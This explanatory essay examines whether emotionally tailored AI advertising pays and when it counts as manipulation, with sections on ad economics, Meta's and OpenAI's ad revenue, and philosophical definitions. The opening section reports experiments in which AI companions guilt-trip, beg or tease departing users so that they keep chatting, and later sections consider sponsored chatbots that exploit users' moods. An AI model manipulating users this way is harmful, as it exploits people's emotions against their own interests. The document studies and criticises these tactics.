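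To test whether manipulative replies keep people talking, researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps, and each person could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would want to stop using the app.

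| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
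| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio calculated from average message counts is nearly 16, but both ratios are large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

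The most openly emotional reply, in which the companion begs the user to stay, was among the least effective and made people much more eager to leave the service. Replies that hinted at something unsaid kept people talking longest, without measurably increasing their wish to stop using the app. These replies worked by making people curious, and the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 75% of people said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

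The team repeated the test of the curiosity reply with 1,160 people and found that the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The tactic apparently works without a close relationship. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but these experiments used paid participants who talked to the chatbot once.

Everyone in a given group also got the same reply, whatever their personality or mood, and the companion wasn't selling anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a trusted companion could casually suggest a product and that its apparent concern could be used to influence the user. That is plausible, but the farewell experiments measured extra minutes and messages, not purchases.

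Getting someone to stay for another minute also doesn't necessarily create a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

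## When better persuasion becomes profit

A small improvement in persuasion can raise an advertiser's profit by a large percentage, but competition can shift most of the gain to the platform or eliminate it. In field tests, AI has increased clicks and sometimes sales, though none of the tests shows that emotional tailoring was the reason.

### The advertiser's sum

An advertiser's profit from a campaign is

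profit = (purchases caused × margin) − cost of the advertisements

Suppose the boot shop pays $10,000 to show an advertisement a million times, which causes 300 purchases. If the shop's margin, what it has left from each sale after paying for the product, is $40, it earns $12,000 and keeps $2,000 after paying for the advertisement. A tailored version that is 7% more persuasive would cause 21 more purchases and bring in another $840, raising profit by 42%.

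The increase is so large because the advertisements cost the same as before. A weaker campaign would benefit less. With 200 purchases, the shop would lose $2,000, and a 7% improvement would cut the loss to $1,440. The shop would need a 25% improvement to break even.

Tailoring also costs money. If a language model wrote a million separate messages for about $700, about $140 of the $840 would be left. The shop could save money by writing a few dozen versions and reusing them, but each version would fit its readers less closely.

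The result changes again if the shop pays per click instead of per showing. If the tailored version gets 7% more clicks at the same price per click, the bill rises to $10,700. If the extra visitors buy as often as the others, profit rises by only 7%, to $2,140. If they buy nothing, profit falls by 35%, to $1,300.

### Who keeps the gain

So far, only the boot shop has had the tool. Now suppose a rival wants the same million showings, and the winner of the auction pays what the other bidder would have paid. Without tailoring, the showings are worth $12,000 to the boot shop and $10,000 to the rival. Tailoring makes them worth 7% more to any seller that uses it.

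| Who has the tool | Shop's earnings before advertising costs | Payment to the platform | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the boot shop | $12,840 | $10,000 | $2,840 |
| Both sellers | $12,840 | $10,700 | $2,140 |

Once the rival has the tool too, the platform collects $700 of the $840 gain. If the showings had been worth $12,000 to both sellers from the start, the platform would collect the whole gain. A seller can keep the gain only if it has something its competitors lack, such as better records of its own customers. Meta's writing tool can't provide such an advantage for long, because Meta also offers it to competing advertisers.

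A powerful platform can also raise prices directly. In August 2024 an American court found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text advertisements in search, according to the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The Department also quotes trial testimony in which Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, agreed that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm. The case was about search, so it doesn't show how much power Meta or OpenAI has over its own prices.

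Buyers may pay as well. In *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2023) modelled a platform that knows what each user would pay for each product. Some buyers shop on the platform and compare offers, while others go straight to one seller's website. The platform earns most by running sellers' campaigns for them. It charges each seller a fixed fee, decides whose product each user sees, and sets the price of the offer.

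Under this arrangement, sellers' prices rise outside the platform. Ruth wouldn't pay $170 on Instagram if the shop's website sold the same boots for $150, so the website price limits what the shop can charge its keenest customers on the platform. The shop therefore raises its website price, and loyal customers who never saw an advertisement pay more. Together, the platform and the sellers make as much profit as a single company would if it owned them all.

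Bergemann and colleagues also tested a privacy rule that stops the platform from using detailed data. The rule lowers prices off the platform, but some people stop buying because they lose their personal discounts. In this model, data improve matching and pricing, not the wording of advertisements. Still, if sellers need a platform's data to tailor their messages, the platform is in a good position to charge for the benefit.

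### When rivals cancel each other out

The extra purchases in these calculations are new sales, but a better advertisement may instead take customers from another seller. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found that persuasion mostly changed which e-book people picked.

Suppose two boot shops each make $2,000 from their campaigns. Tailoring costs $300 and moves 21 purchases, worth $840, from the other shop.

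| | Other shop doesn't tailor | Other shop tailors |
|---|---|---|
| **This shop doesn't tailor** | $2,000 | $1,160 |
| **This shop tailors** | $2,540 | $1,700 |

The figures are this shop's profit. The shop earns more by tailoring its ads, whether or not its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both tailor their ads and make $1,700 each, although they would have made $2,000 each if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The company that sells the tool gains $600, and the number of boots sold stays the same.

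The spending does some good if customers end up with boots that suit them better. An advertisement about Saturday walks might lead Ruth to a shop she prefers. But an advertisement that only makes one of two identical pairs seem more appealing would be a waste for everyone except the tool's supplier.

Sellers caught in this situation might welcome a rule that limits advertising. The United States banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971, and the industry's advertising spending fell sharply. But *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that spending passed its old level within five years, and attributes 74% of the increase to industry dynamics and 26% to learning. Economists have reached mixed conclusions about whether the ban raised the companies' profits. A rule against one form of tailoring might similarly push sellers to compete in other ways.

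### Returns and lost customers

An advertisement that reaches someone at a weak moment may lead them to buy something they soon regret. Suppose each returned pair costs the boot shop its $40 margin plus $15 for postage and handling. If tailoring raised the return rate by five percentage points, the shop would get about 16 more of its 321 pairs back. That would cost $880, slightly more than the $840 that tailoring had brought in.

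Lost trust could do the same damage less visibly. If a regular customer is worth $80 in future profit, driving away 11 people in a million would cancel the shop's gain. Some of those people might never have clicked on anything, so the shop would have no record of what went wrong.

The best evidence on product returns is fairly reassuring. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) followed purchases at a large international online retailer for a year. Return rates fell by 3.9% after the retailer introduced AI-written product descriptions and by 11.4% after it introduced AI-written marketing messages. Customer ratings did not get worse. But customers who bought after getting a marketing message spent only about $15 on average, and many people wouldn't bother to send back a $15 purchase they regretted. The study had no data on whether customers trusted the retailer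 less over time.

### Why the gain is hard to detect

To find out whether tailoring caused those 21 extra purchases, the boot shop could show each version to a random group of people. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p / δ²

where p is the share of people who buy and δ is the difference the shop wants to detect. The 16 gives the test about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, by the usual statistical standard. If each showing reaches a different person, 300 purchases per million is a rate of 0.03%, and 7% of that is 0.0021%. So

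n ≈ 16 × 0.0003 / 0.000021² ≈ 11 million

With two groups, the shop would need 22 million people and about $220,000 of advertising. If it split its $10,000 campaign between the two versions instead, it would expect 150 purchases from one and about 160 from the other. More than a quarter of the time, the worse version would get more purchases.

People who would have bought anyway make the difference between the versions harder to detect. If there were 900 of them per million, they would add random variation to sales without adding to that difference, and each group would need about 44 million people.

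Clicks are much easier to measure. If 3% of people click, the shop can detect a 7% difference with about 109,000 people in each group, a hundredth of the number it needs for purchases.

Large companies have trouble measuring sales effects too. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments, most of them reaching millions of people, with large American retailers and brokerages. In the typical experiment, the range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even could have lost half its cost or earned a 50% profit. The paper concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, the equivalent of following 10 million people for a week.

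Lewis and Rao's earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with figures from a typical retail campaign. The campaign cost 14 cents per person and ran for about two weeks. In that time people spent an average of $7 with the retailer, but most bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise spending by 35 cents per person. A test with 200,000 people would fail to detect even that healthy return 74% of the time.

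That test measures only whether the campaign worked at all. If tailoring made it 7% more effective, spending would rise by another 2.5 cents per person. By the same arithmetic, the retailer would need about 150 million people in each group to detect the change, so the whole test would take nearly everyone in the United States.

Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small companies or new products. Companies can also reduce the random variation by adjusting for each person's past purchases, which lets them run a smaller test. But most shops couldn't run even a much smaller test.

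Without a randomised test, a company can easily overestimate the effect of its advertising. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement costs half a cent per person and earns $30 from each purchase it causes, so it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. Suppose it does exactly that, but is also targeted at people whose chance of buying was already higher than everyone else's by one in 1,000. A company that simply compared people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't would then measure seven times the true effect.

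Timing can mislead a company in the same way. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) gives the example of companies that advertise more during the holidays or just before weekends, when demand rises anyway. A company might also advertise more after a period of weak sales, when sales would probably have recovered without the extra advertising. If the boot shop introduced tailored messages in November, it could easily credit them with sales caused by the first snow.

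A platform can combine its advertisers' results and learn more than any of them could alone. Meta, for example, could detect a small gain across nearly 35,000 advertisers that most of them could not have detected themselves. Advertisers may therefore have to take the platform's word for how well its tools work, and the platform profits when they believe it.

### Field tests that count clicks

In the test of those 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates rose by 6.7%, with a plausible range from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers got more clicks from about the same number of showings. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, although they counted only clicks.

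Emotion may have played some part. Meta built the new model from an earlier one, which had learned from advertisements that people and software had rewritten according to instructions such as "empathize", "make clear" and "focus selling point". Training on clicks could have favoured any of these approaches, and the results don't show which. The text was not tailored to the person who saw it.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, studied how an AI agent's personality suited the person making an advertisement with it, rather than the person who would see it. They paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and instructed each agent to behave as if it had certain personality traits, such as high extraversion or low conscientiousness. The study therefore offers no direct evidence about matching advertisements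 to viewers' personalities.

Some pairings produced worse work. When extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, other people rated their advertisements 0.39 standard deviations lower. The researchers then ran a sample of the advertisements on X, where they appeared nearly 5 million times. Advertisements whose text scored one standard deviation higher for quality got 7.0% more clicks. From these two results, the researchers estimate that avoiding a bad pairing could improve click-through rates by about 2.7%.

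The platform chose who saw each advertisement, so some of the difference in clicks may have come from showing the advertisements to different kinds of people. The clicks also led to a free report, which is easier to promote than a product people must pay for. The experiment supports the value of well-written advertisements in general, but it did not test the effect of matching a message to its reader.

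### From clicks to customers

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that shows how often clicks can fail to lead to purchases. The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers that send Meta data about purchases on their own websites. Meta's software uses these data to show advertisements to people who seem likely to buy.

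*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. For a small share of the traffic, the software switched from targeting likely buyers to targeting people likely to click. Under both systems, the researchers randomly withheld the advertisement from some people to measure its incremental effect.

The median cost of winning a customer was $38.16 with the purchase data. Without it, the cost would rise 31% to $49.93 if effectiveness fell by the median amount. At the boot shop's margin of $40, that would turn a profit of $1.84 per customer into a loss of $9.93. Small advertisers suffered more than large ones.

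These gains come from targeting, because the data changed who saw the advertisement, not what it said. They also give reason for caution about results based on clicks. Software that targeted people likely to click won fewer customers for the same money, and software that writes advertisements to get clicks could have the same weakness.

The researchers caution that ad prices might change if every advertiser lost the data at once. If bids fell, advertisers as a group would lose less than 31%. For the same reason, the first advertiser to use a better writing tool may gain more from it than advertisers do once they all have it.

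### Field tests that count sales

Fang and colleagues measured sales directly at the retailer whose returns they studied. The retailer tested AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024, and the researchers obtained detailed sales data for five of them.

| Use of AI | What it was compared with | Change in sales | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | An automatic reply that no help was available | +16.3% | Yes |
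| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | Yes |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, where they existed | +2.1% | Yes |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | Human-written messages | +1.6% | No |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | No |

The size of the gain depended heavily on what customers had before. The chatbot's gain was 16.3% compared with no help. Compared with human staff, it was 3.7%, which could easily be due to chance. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that previously had no description or one shorter than 50 words, and made no clear difference for the rest.

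The researchers didn't see the chatbot's conversations, so they can't tell whether it gave people useful facts or talked them into buying. Customers with little experience of the site responded most to several of the tools. Fang and colleagues suggest these customers may have needed more help finding things, but inexperienced shoppers could also be easier to persuade.

The Google titles show that AI can make advertising worse. They got fewer views and clicks than the old titles. The retailer had not trained the model for this task, and the model tended to remove popular phrases such as "New Arrival".

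The marketing messages come closest to tailoring. The retailer normally wrote about 2,000 different messages for its customers, and AI produced nearly 2.7 million. In a one-day comparison of 13.7 million people, the group assigned to AI clicked 3.1% more often and was 3.0% more likely to buy something. Only about 40% of that group got AI-written messages, so the effect on people who read them may have been larger.

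The effect on how much people spent is much less certain. Even with nearly 14 million people in the experiment, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 8%, so Lewis and Rao's problem remained.

Nor does the experiment separate tailoring from better or more varied writing, or compare emotional messages with plain ones.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four successful tools together would add between $4.63 and $5.18 in sales per customer per year, assuming the effects last and can be added together. More than half, $2.63, comes from understanding what people were searching for. The marketing messages contribute between 15 and 37 cents. At an assumed margin of 20%, that is 3 to 7 cents of profit per customer per year, before the cost of writing the messages.

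## What advertising revenue in 2026 shows

Advertising is growing quickly at Meta and OpenAI, which both use AI to decide who sees which advertisement. Their figures show that businesses are buying more advertising, but can't show whether emotional tailoring is one of the reasons.

### Meta's third quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising, 26% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). It showed 10% more ads and charged an average of 14% more for each, which together account for nearly all the growth (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). At the old prices, the extra ads would have brought in about $5 billion of the $13 billion increase.

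A company can show more advertisements by gaining users, keeping people in its apps longer, or putting more advertisements in each feed, without making the advertisements more persuasive. The price rise could reflect tailoring. If tailoring made every seller's advertisements 14% more effective, competition in the auction could push prices up by about that much. But prices would also rise if more sellers wanted the same space, or if Meta showed the same advertisements to people more likely to buy.

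Meta said that AI had helped engagement and advertising income, but did not say how much of the growth came from it. It gave figures for one tool, an AI assistant that makes recommendations to businesses. Compared with similar businesses that didn't use the recommendations, those that did got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion and increased their advertising spending by 9%. The two figures probably cover different campaigns, since paying 9% more for 5% more conversions would raise the cost of each by about 4%. Growing businesses may also be more willing both to try a new tool and to spend more. Meta's test of its ad-writing model is better evidence because it assigned advertisers at random.

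Profit is an even worse guide to how well the advertisements worked. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $12.99 billion, down 37%. The main cause was a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without it, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is a rise of about 11%, less than half the growth in revenue, because Meta's other costs rose by about 36%.

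Meta also spent $34.9 billion on capital investment, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Much of the investment is for AI, but the same computers can train chatbots and run advertising auctions, so nobody outside Meta can work out what its advertising AI costs. The revenue includes money from fraudulent advertisers, so it doesn't measure how much buyers benefit.

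### ChatGPT's $1 billion run rate

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its advertising run rate rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion by 31 August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. On 21 October, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the service would reach 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

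OpenAI had received much less than $1 billion from ChatGPT ads by August. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, traces the $1 billion run rate to an estimate of about $83 million in monthly revenue, multiplied by twelve. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month from March, the total by the end of August would have been about $210 million.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's target for 2026 was $2.5 billion in advertising revenue. Growth from $100 million to $1 billion in five months is nearly 60% a month. Even if that rate continued until December, the year's total would be about $1.4 billion.

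Much of the growth probably came from selling in more places. OpenAI's advertisements ran in one country in early April and in more than 40 by the end of August, and a new buying tool opened the service to small businesses in May. OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Filling unused space can raise revenue even if no advertisement becomes more persuasive.

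MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, several days before OpenAI announced the milestone, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements. These are anecdotes, and an agency that had found a cheap source of customers would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Those complaints are compatible with rapid growth, because $83 million a month from 20,000 advertisers is only about $4,000 each, which many companies could spend on a trial. During the pilot, someone quoted by Digiday said that neither advertisers nor OpenAI knew what a ChatGPT user was worth.

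OpenAI's August announcement included a success story about an online shop that made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. Whether that is profitable depends on the shop's margin. The boot shop keeps $40 from each $150 pair, so $3 in sales would leave it with 80 cents, a loss of 20 cents on every dollar of advertising. It would need $3.75 in sales to break even, assuming none of the buyers would have bought the boots without the ads.

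OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If it paid $4 per click, the boot shop would break even if one in ten visitors bought boots because of the advertisement. In the earlier Instagram example, only one in 25 visitors bought boots. Targeting could still make the price reasonable, because someone who has just asked ChatGPT which boots to buy may be much more likely to buy than someone scrolling through photographs.

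### How ChatGPT picks an advertisement

Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT which boots would suit muddy trails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It then looks for advertisements that match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
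3. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. It also applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforces OpenAI's policies and removes duplicates.
4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

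OpenAI's auction, like Instagram's, accounts for relevance as well as the bid, and the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. The system uses the advertisement's text and the page it links to. Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their products may be relevant.

Most of this is targeting, but a seller could use it to tailor ads by mood. The boot shop could submit one ad about waterproofing and another about Saturday walks, with a hint that the second suits people new in town. If Ruth mentioned that she had just moved, the system might choose the second. OpenAI says it will build safeguards against narrow targeting, which might rule out some of these hints.

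OpenAI is also starting to change the advertisements themselves. A system it introduced in October can alter headlines, resize images and translate text to make advertisements more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). These changes aren't necessarily emotional, but software that can tailor a headline to a conversation could also tailor it to the user's mood.

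OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September. After clicking an advertisement, a person can talk to a business's sponsored chatbot, which could answer Ruth's objection to the price. The test resembles the e-book experiments more closely than ChatGPT's other advertisements do, although Ruth would have chosen to click an advertisement first. Salvi and colleagues found that labels made little clear difference to the chatbots' influence, so knowing who sponsors the agent may not protect her much.

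### Private conversations and sensitive subjects

The models and code that select advertisements are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers, so a fault in the advertising system doesn't delay an answer. The separation is consistent with OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence answers, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI keeps the promise, because a company could separate the two systems and still train the answering model in ways that helped advertisers.

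The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't check for this bias because they have no access to the training data or methods. Researchers could still check for part of it by putting the same shopping questions to free accounts and to ad-free paid accounts, then seeing whether the free accounts got more recommendations for advertisers' products. This test would miss any bias that OpenAI had built into both.

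OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, says the system can use the current topic and a person's past chats and reactions to advertisements to choose which advertisements to show. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. People can switch off personalisation, delete the data used for advertising, or refuse advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to people who say they are under 18 or whom its software judges to be under 18.

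OpenAI's ban on advertisements near sensitive subjects, including mental health, should keep the boot shop's advertisement away from a conversation about depression. But the NYU Stern Center asks how a language model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. If Ruth writes that she has just moved, knows nobody and wants a hobby, she could be asking for help with loneliness or for things to do on Saturdays. If 50 million people discussed their mental health in a week and the filter missed just 1% of them, 500,000 people could see advertisements beside those conversations.

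The ban covers where an advertisement appears. If Ruth talked about feeling low on Monday and asked about boots on Tuesday, Tuesday's advertisement would not be near a sensitive subject, even if something she wrote on Monday had helped to select it. To prevent that, OpenAI would also need to keep sensitive chats out of personalisation.

### Revenue per user

Meta earns far more from each user than OpenAI does. A rough estimate of Meta's annual advertising revenue per user is four times its quarterly advertising revenue divided by 3.5 billion, about the number of people who used its apps each day in late 2025. For ChatGPT, the estimate is the August run rate divided by the 1 billion people who used it each week.

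| Company | Advertising revenue at a yearly pace | Users | Revenue per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $252 billion | 3.5 billion a day (assumed) | $72 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | 1 billion a week | $1 |

The comparison isn't quite fair. More people use Meta's apps in a week than in a day, so its revenue per weekly user would be lower. ChatGPT's user total includes paying subscribers who see no advertisements and people in countries where OpenAI didn't yet sell any. If only half of its users could see advertisements, it would earn $2 from each user who could.

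Many people also use ChatGPT for things that have little to do with shopping. OpenAI says that 20% of users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. If all the revenue came from those users, it would be $5 a year for each of them. None of these adjustments nearly closes the gap with Meta, but a new business with unsold ad space isn't a fair test of how well chatbots sell things.

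OpenAI hopes to make $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030. With 1.2 billion users, that would be $83 per user a year, more than Meta earns per user now. The target gives OpenAI a strong reason to try anything that makes advertisements more valuable, but it doesn't depend on emotional tailoring, because the company could reach it with more users, more advertisements or higher prices.

If tailoring raised revenue by 7%, OpenAI would gain 7 cents per user per year at its August rate, while Meta would gain about $5 per user, or nearly $18 billion in total. A smaller gain could easily go unnoticed in published accounts, because a 1% increase would have added about $600 million to Meta's third quarter, less than a twentieth of that quarter's growth in advertising revenue.

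### Companies that refuse advertising

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, promised on 4 February to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising. Four days later, it publicised the promise with Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbots. The promise removes one conflict of interest, because no seller can pay for a place beside Claude's answers. It is also useful marketing for a company whose customers pay for its models.

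OpenAI keeps advertisements out of its Plus, Pro and Business plans, so it partly agrees that people will pay to avoid them. The people who see the advertisements are therefore mostly those who pay little or nothing, and they may also be the least able to afford a bad purchase.

A chatbot company can have a reason to influence purchases even if it shows no ads. Meta's new personal agent, Muse, can help people shop, and the average purchase is above $200, according to EconoTimes' report on Meta's results. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. Meta has named fees on sales as a possible source of income. If Meta took a percentage of each purchase, it would earn more when Muse recommended a $250 pair of boots instead of a $150 pair. A promise to refuse advertising therefore doesn't fully protect users unless it also covers commissions.

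### What Meta and OpenAI could disclose

Either company could find out what emotional tailoring adds by running a randomised test on its own users. It would show two groups advertisements for the same products, selected with the same information about users' interests and written by the same language model. The model would also get an estimate of each person's personality or mood, but only for one group. The company would have to prevent divergent delivery between the groups.

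Meta and ChatGPT each have enough users for such a test. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 7% difference in rare purchases takes about 22 million people, which is less than 1% of Meta's daily users and about 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A useful report would give the number of purchases the ads caused in each group, the number of returns, and separate results for people whom the software had judged lonely or anxious.

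A test on individual users would still not detect any rise in advertising prices once every seller had the tool. To measure that, the company could switch tailoring on for every advertiser in some randomly chosen cities and leave it off in others. If sales rose in the cities with tailoring but advertising prices rose just as much, the company would be keeping most of the gain. It would also have to publish how often it changes an advertisement's wording or picture to suit the viewer, and whether its models use any estimate of mood to do so. Without that information, nobody could tell how much of its revenue the result applied to.

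## When an emotional appeal is manipulation, and what the buyer loses

Whether an advertisement is manipulative depends on how it influences the buyer's decision, not on whether the buyer loses by it. Someone can be manipulated into a purchase and end up delighted with it, or can regret buying something that was advertised honestly, because the loss depends on what the product turns out to be worth. The seller's profit doesn't show whether the buyer was manipulated or lost out.

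### Definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that targets and exploits a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. The weakness may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear.

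The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, and a road sign warning of deer is clearly not one. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice, but it also leaves room for disagreement about how much reflection is enough. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a "form of trickery" that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice.

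In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as trying to move someone away from certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job, and her partner Jack reminds her of it while they argue about whose family to visit for the holidays. Her worry is reasonable but has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack uses it to get his way.

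Noggle judges the ideals by the manipulator's own opinion. He treats lying the same way, since someone who says something false isn't lying if they believe it. By this standard, an advertiser who sincerely believes in an emotional pitch isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle doubts there are many such advertisers. According to the publisher's description, his later book, *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

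None of these definitions exactly matches what people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), written by Noggle and revised in 2026, points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, which is a problem for defining manipulation as hidden influence. Nagging also needn't trick anyone, which is a problem for Noggle's own approach. Dressing up for a job interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, yet few would call it manipulative. To account for cases like nagging, some philosophers count pressure as a separate kind of manipulation. The companion chatbots that begged users not to leave would fit that description.

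Susser and colleagues reply that someone who uses an obvious guilt trip is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. They argue that once people notice an influence, they can take it into account. This seems too optimistic about guilt, which can work on people who know exactly what is happening.

### Testing the definitions on three advertisements

- **A charity's photograph.** A charity shows a picture of a hungry child and asks for $20.
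- **A travel offer.** Ruth tells a chatbot that she is exhausted, and it shows her an advertisement for a weekend by the sea.
- **A loan offer.** At midnight, Ruth types in a panic that she is $500 short for tomorrow's rent. A lender whose software looks for signs of panic offers her the money within ten minutes. The fee is $75 for two weeks, an annual rate of 390%.

| Advertisement | Hidden exploitation of a weakness? | Too little reflection? | Attempt to create a faulty state of mind? |
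|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's photograph | No, if everyone sees the same picture | Probably not, if it explains what the money does | No, if the charity thinks the suffering deserves this much attention |
| Travel offer | Only if the seller secretly uses her tiredness against her | Depends on whether she has the time and facts to compare offers | No, if the seller thinks the trip would help |
| Loan offer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the lender sincerely thinks the loan is her best option |

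Noggle discusses a case much like the charity's, in which someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener feels sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. This is not manipulation, because the sadness moves the listener towards an appropriate response. The charity's appeal becomes manipulative if the charity conceals that most of the money pays for salaries and fundraising.

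Tailoring could also affect whether an appeal is manipulation. Suppose software has learned that Ruth gives more when she feels lonely, and the charity shows her a picture of a lonely old man for that reason. She doesn't know why the charity chose it. Susser and colleagues could call this manipulation. Noggle might not, if the man really needs help and the charity thinks her sympathy is appropriate.

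Tiredness is a reason to want a rest, and it may also make people less careful about comparing prices. When Ruth says she is exhausted, a travel company can respond to either fact. An ad that reads "You said you were exhausted. This hotel is quiet, and you can cancel until Friday" openly addresses her reason for wanting a rest. The same offer at a higher price with a ten-minute countdown takes advantage of her carelessness. All three definitions can distinguish these ads, even though the software selected both using the same sentence from her.

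The loan offer is the clearest case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues give almost the same example, of banks aiming high-interest loans at financially desperate people. Sunstein says the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the influence bypasses deliberation. Both conditions would hold if Ruth accepted the loan without thinking.

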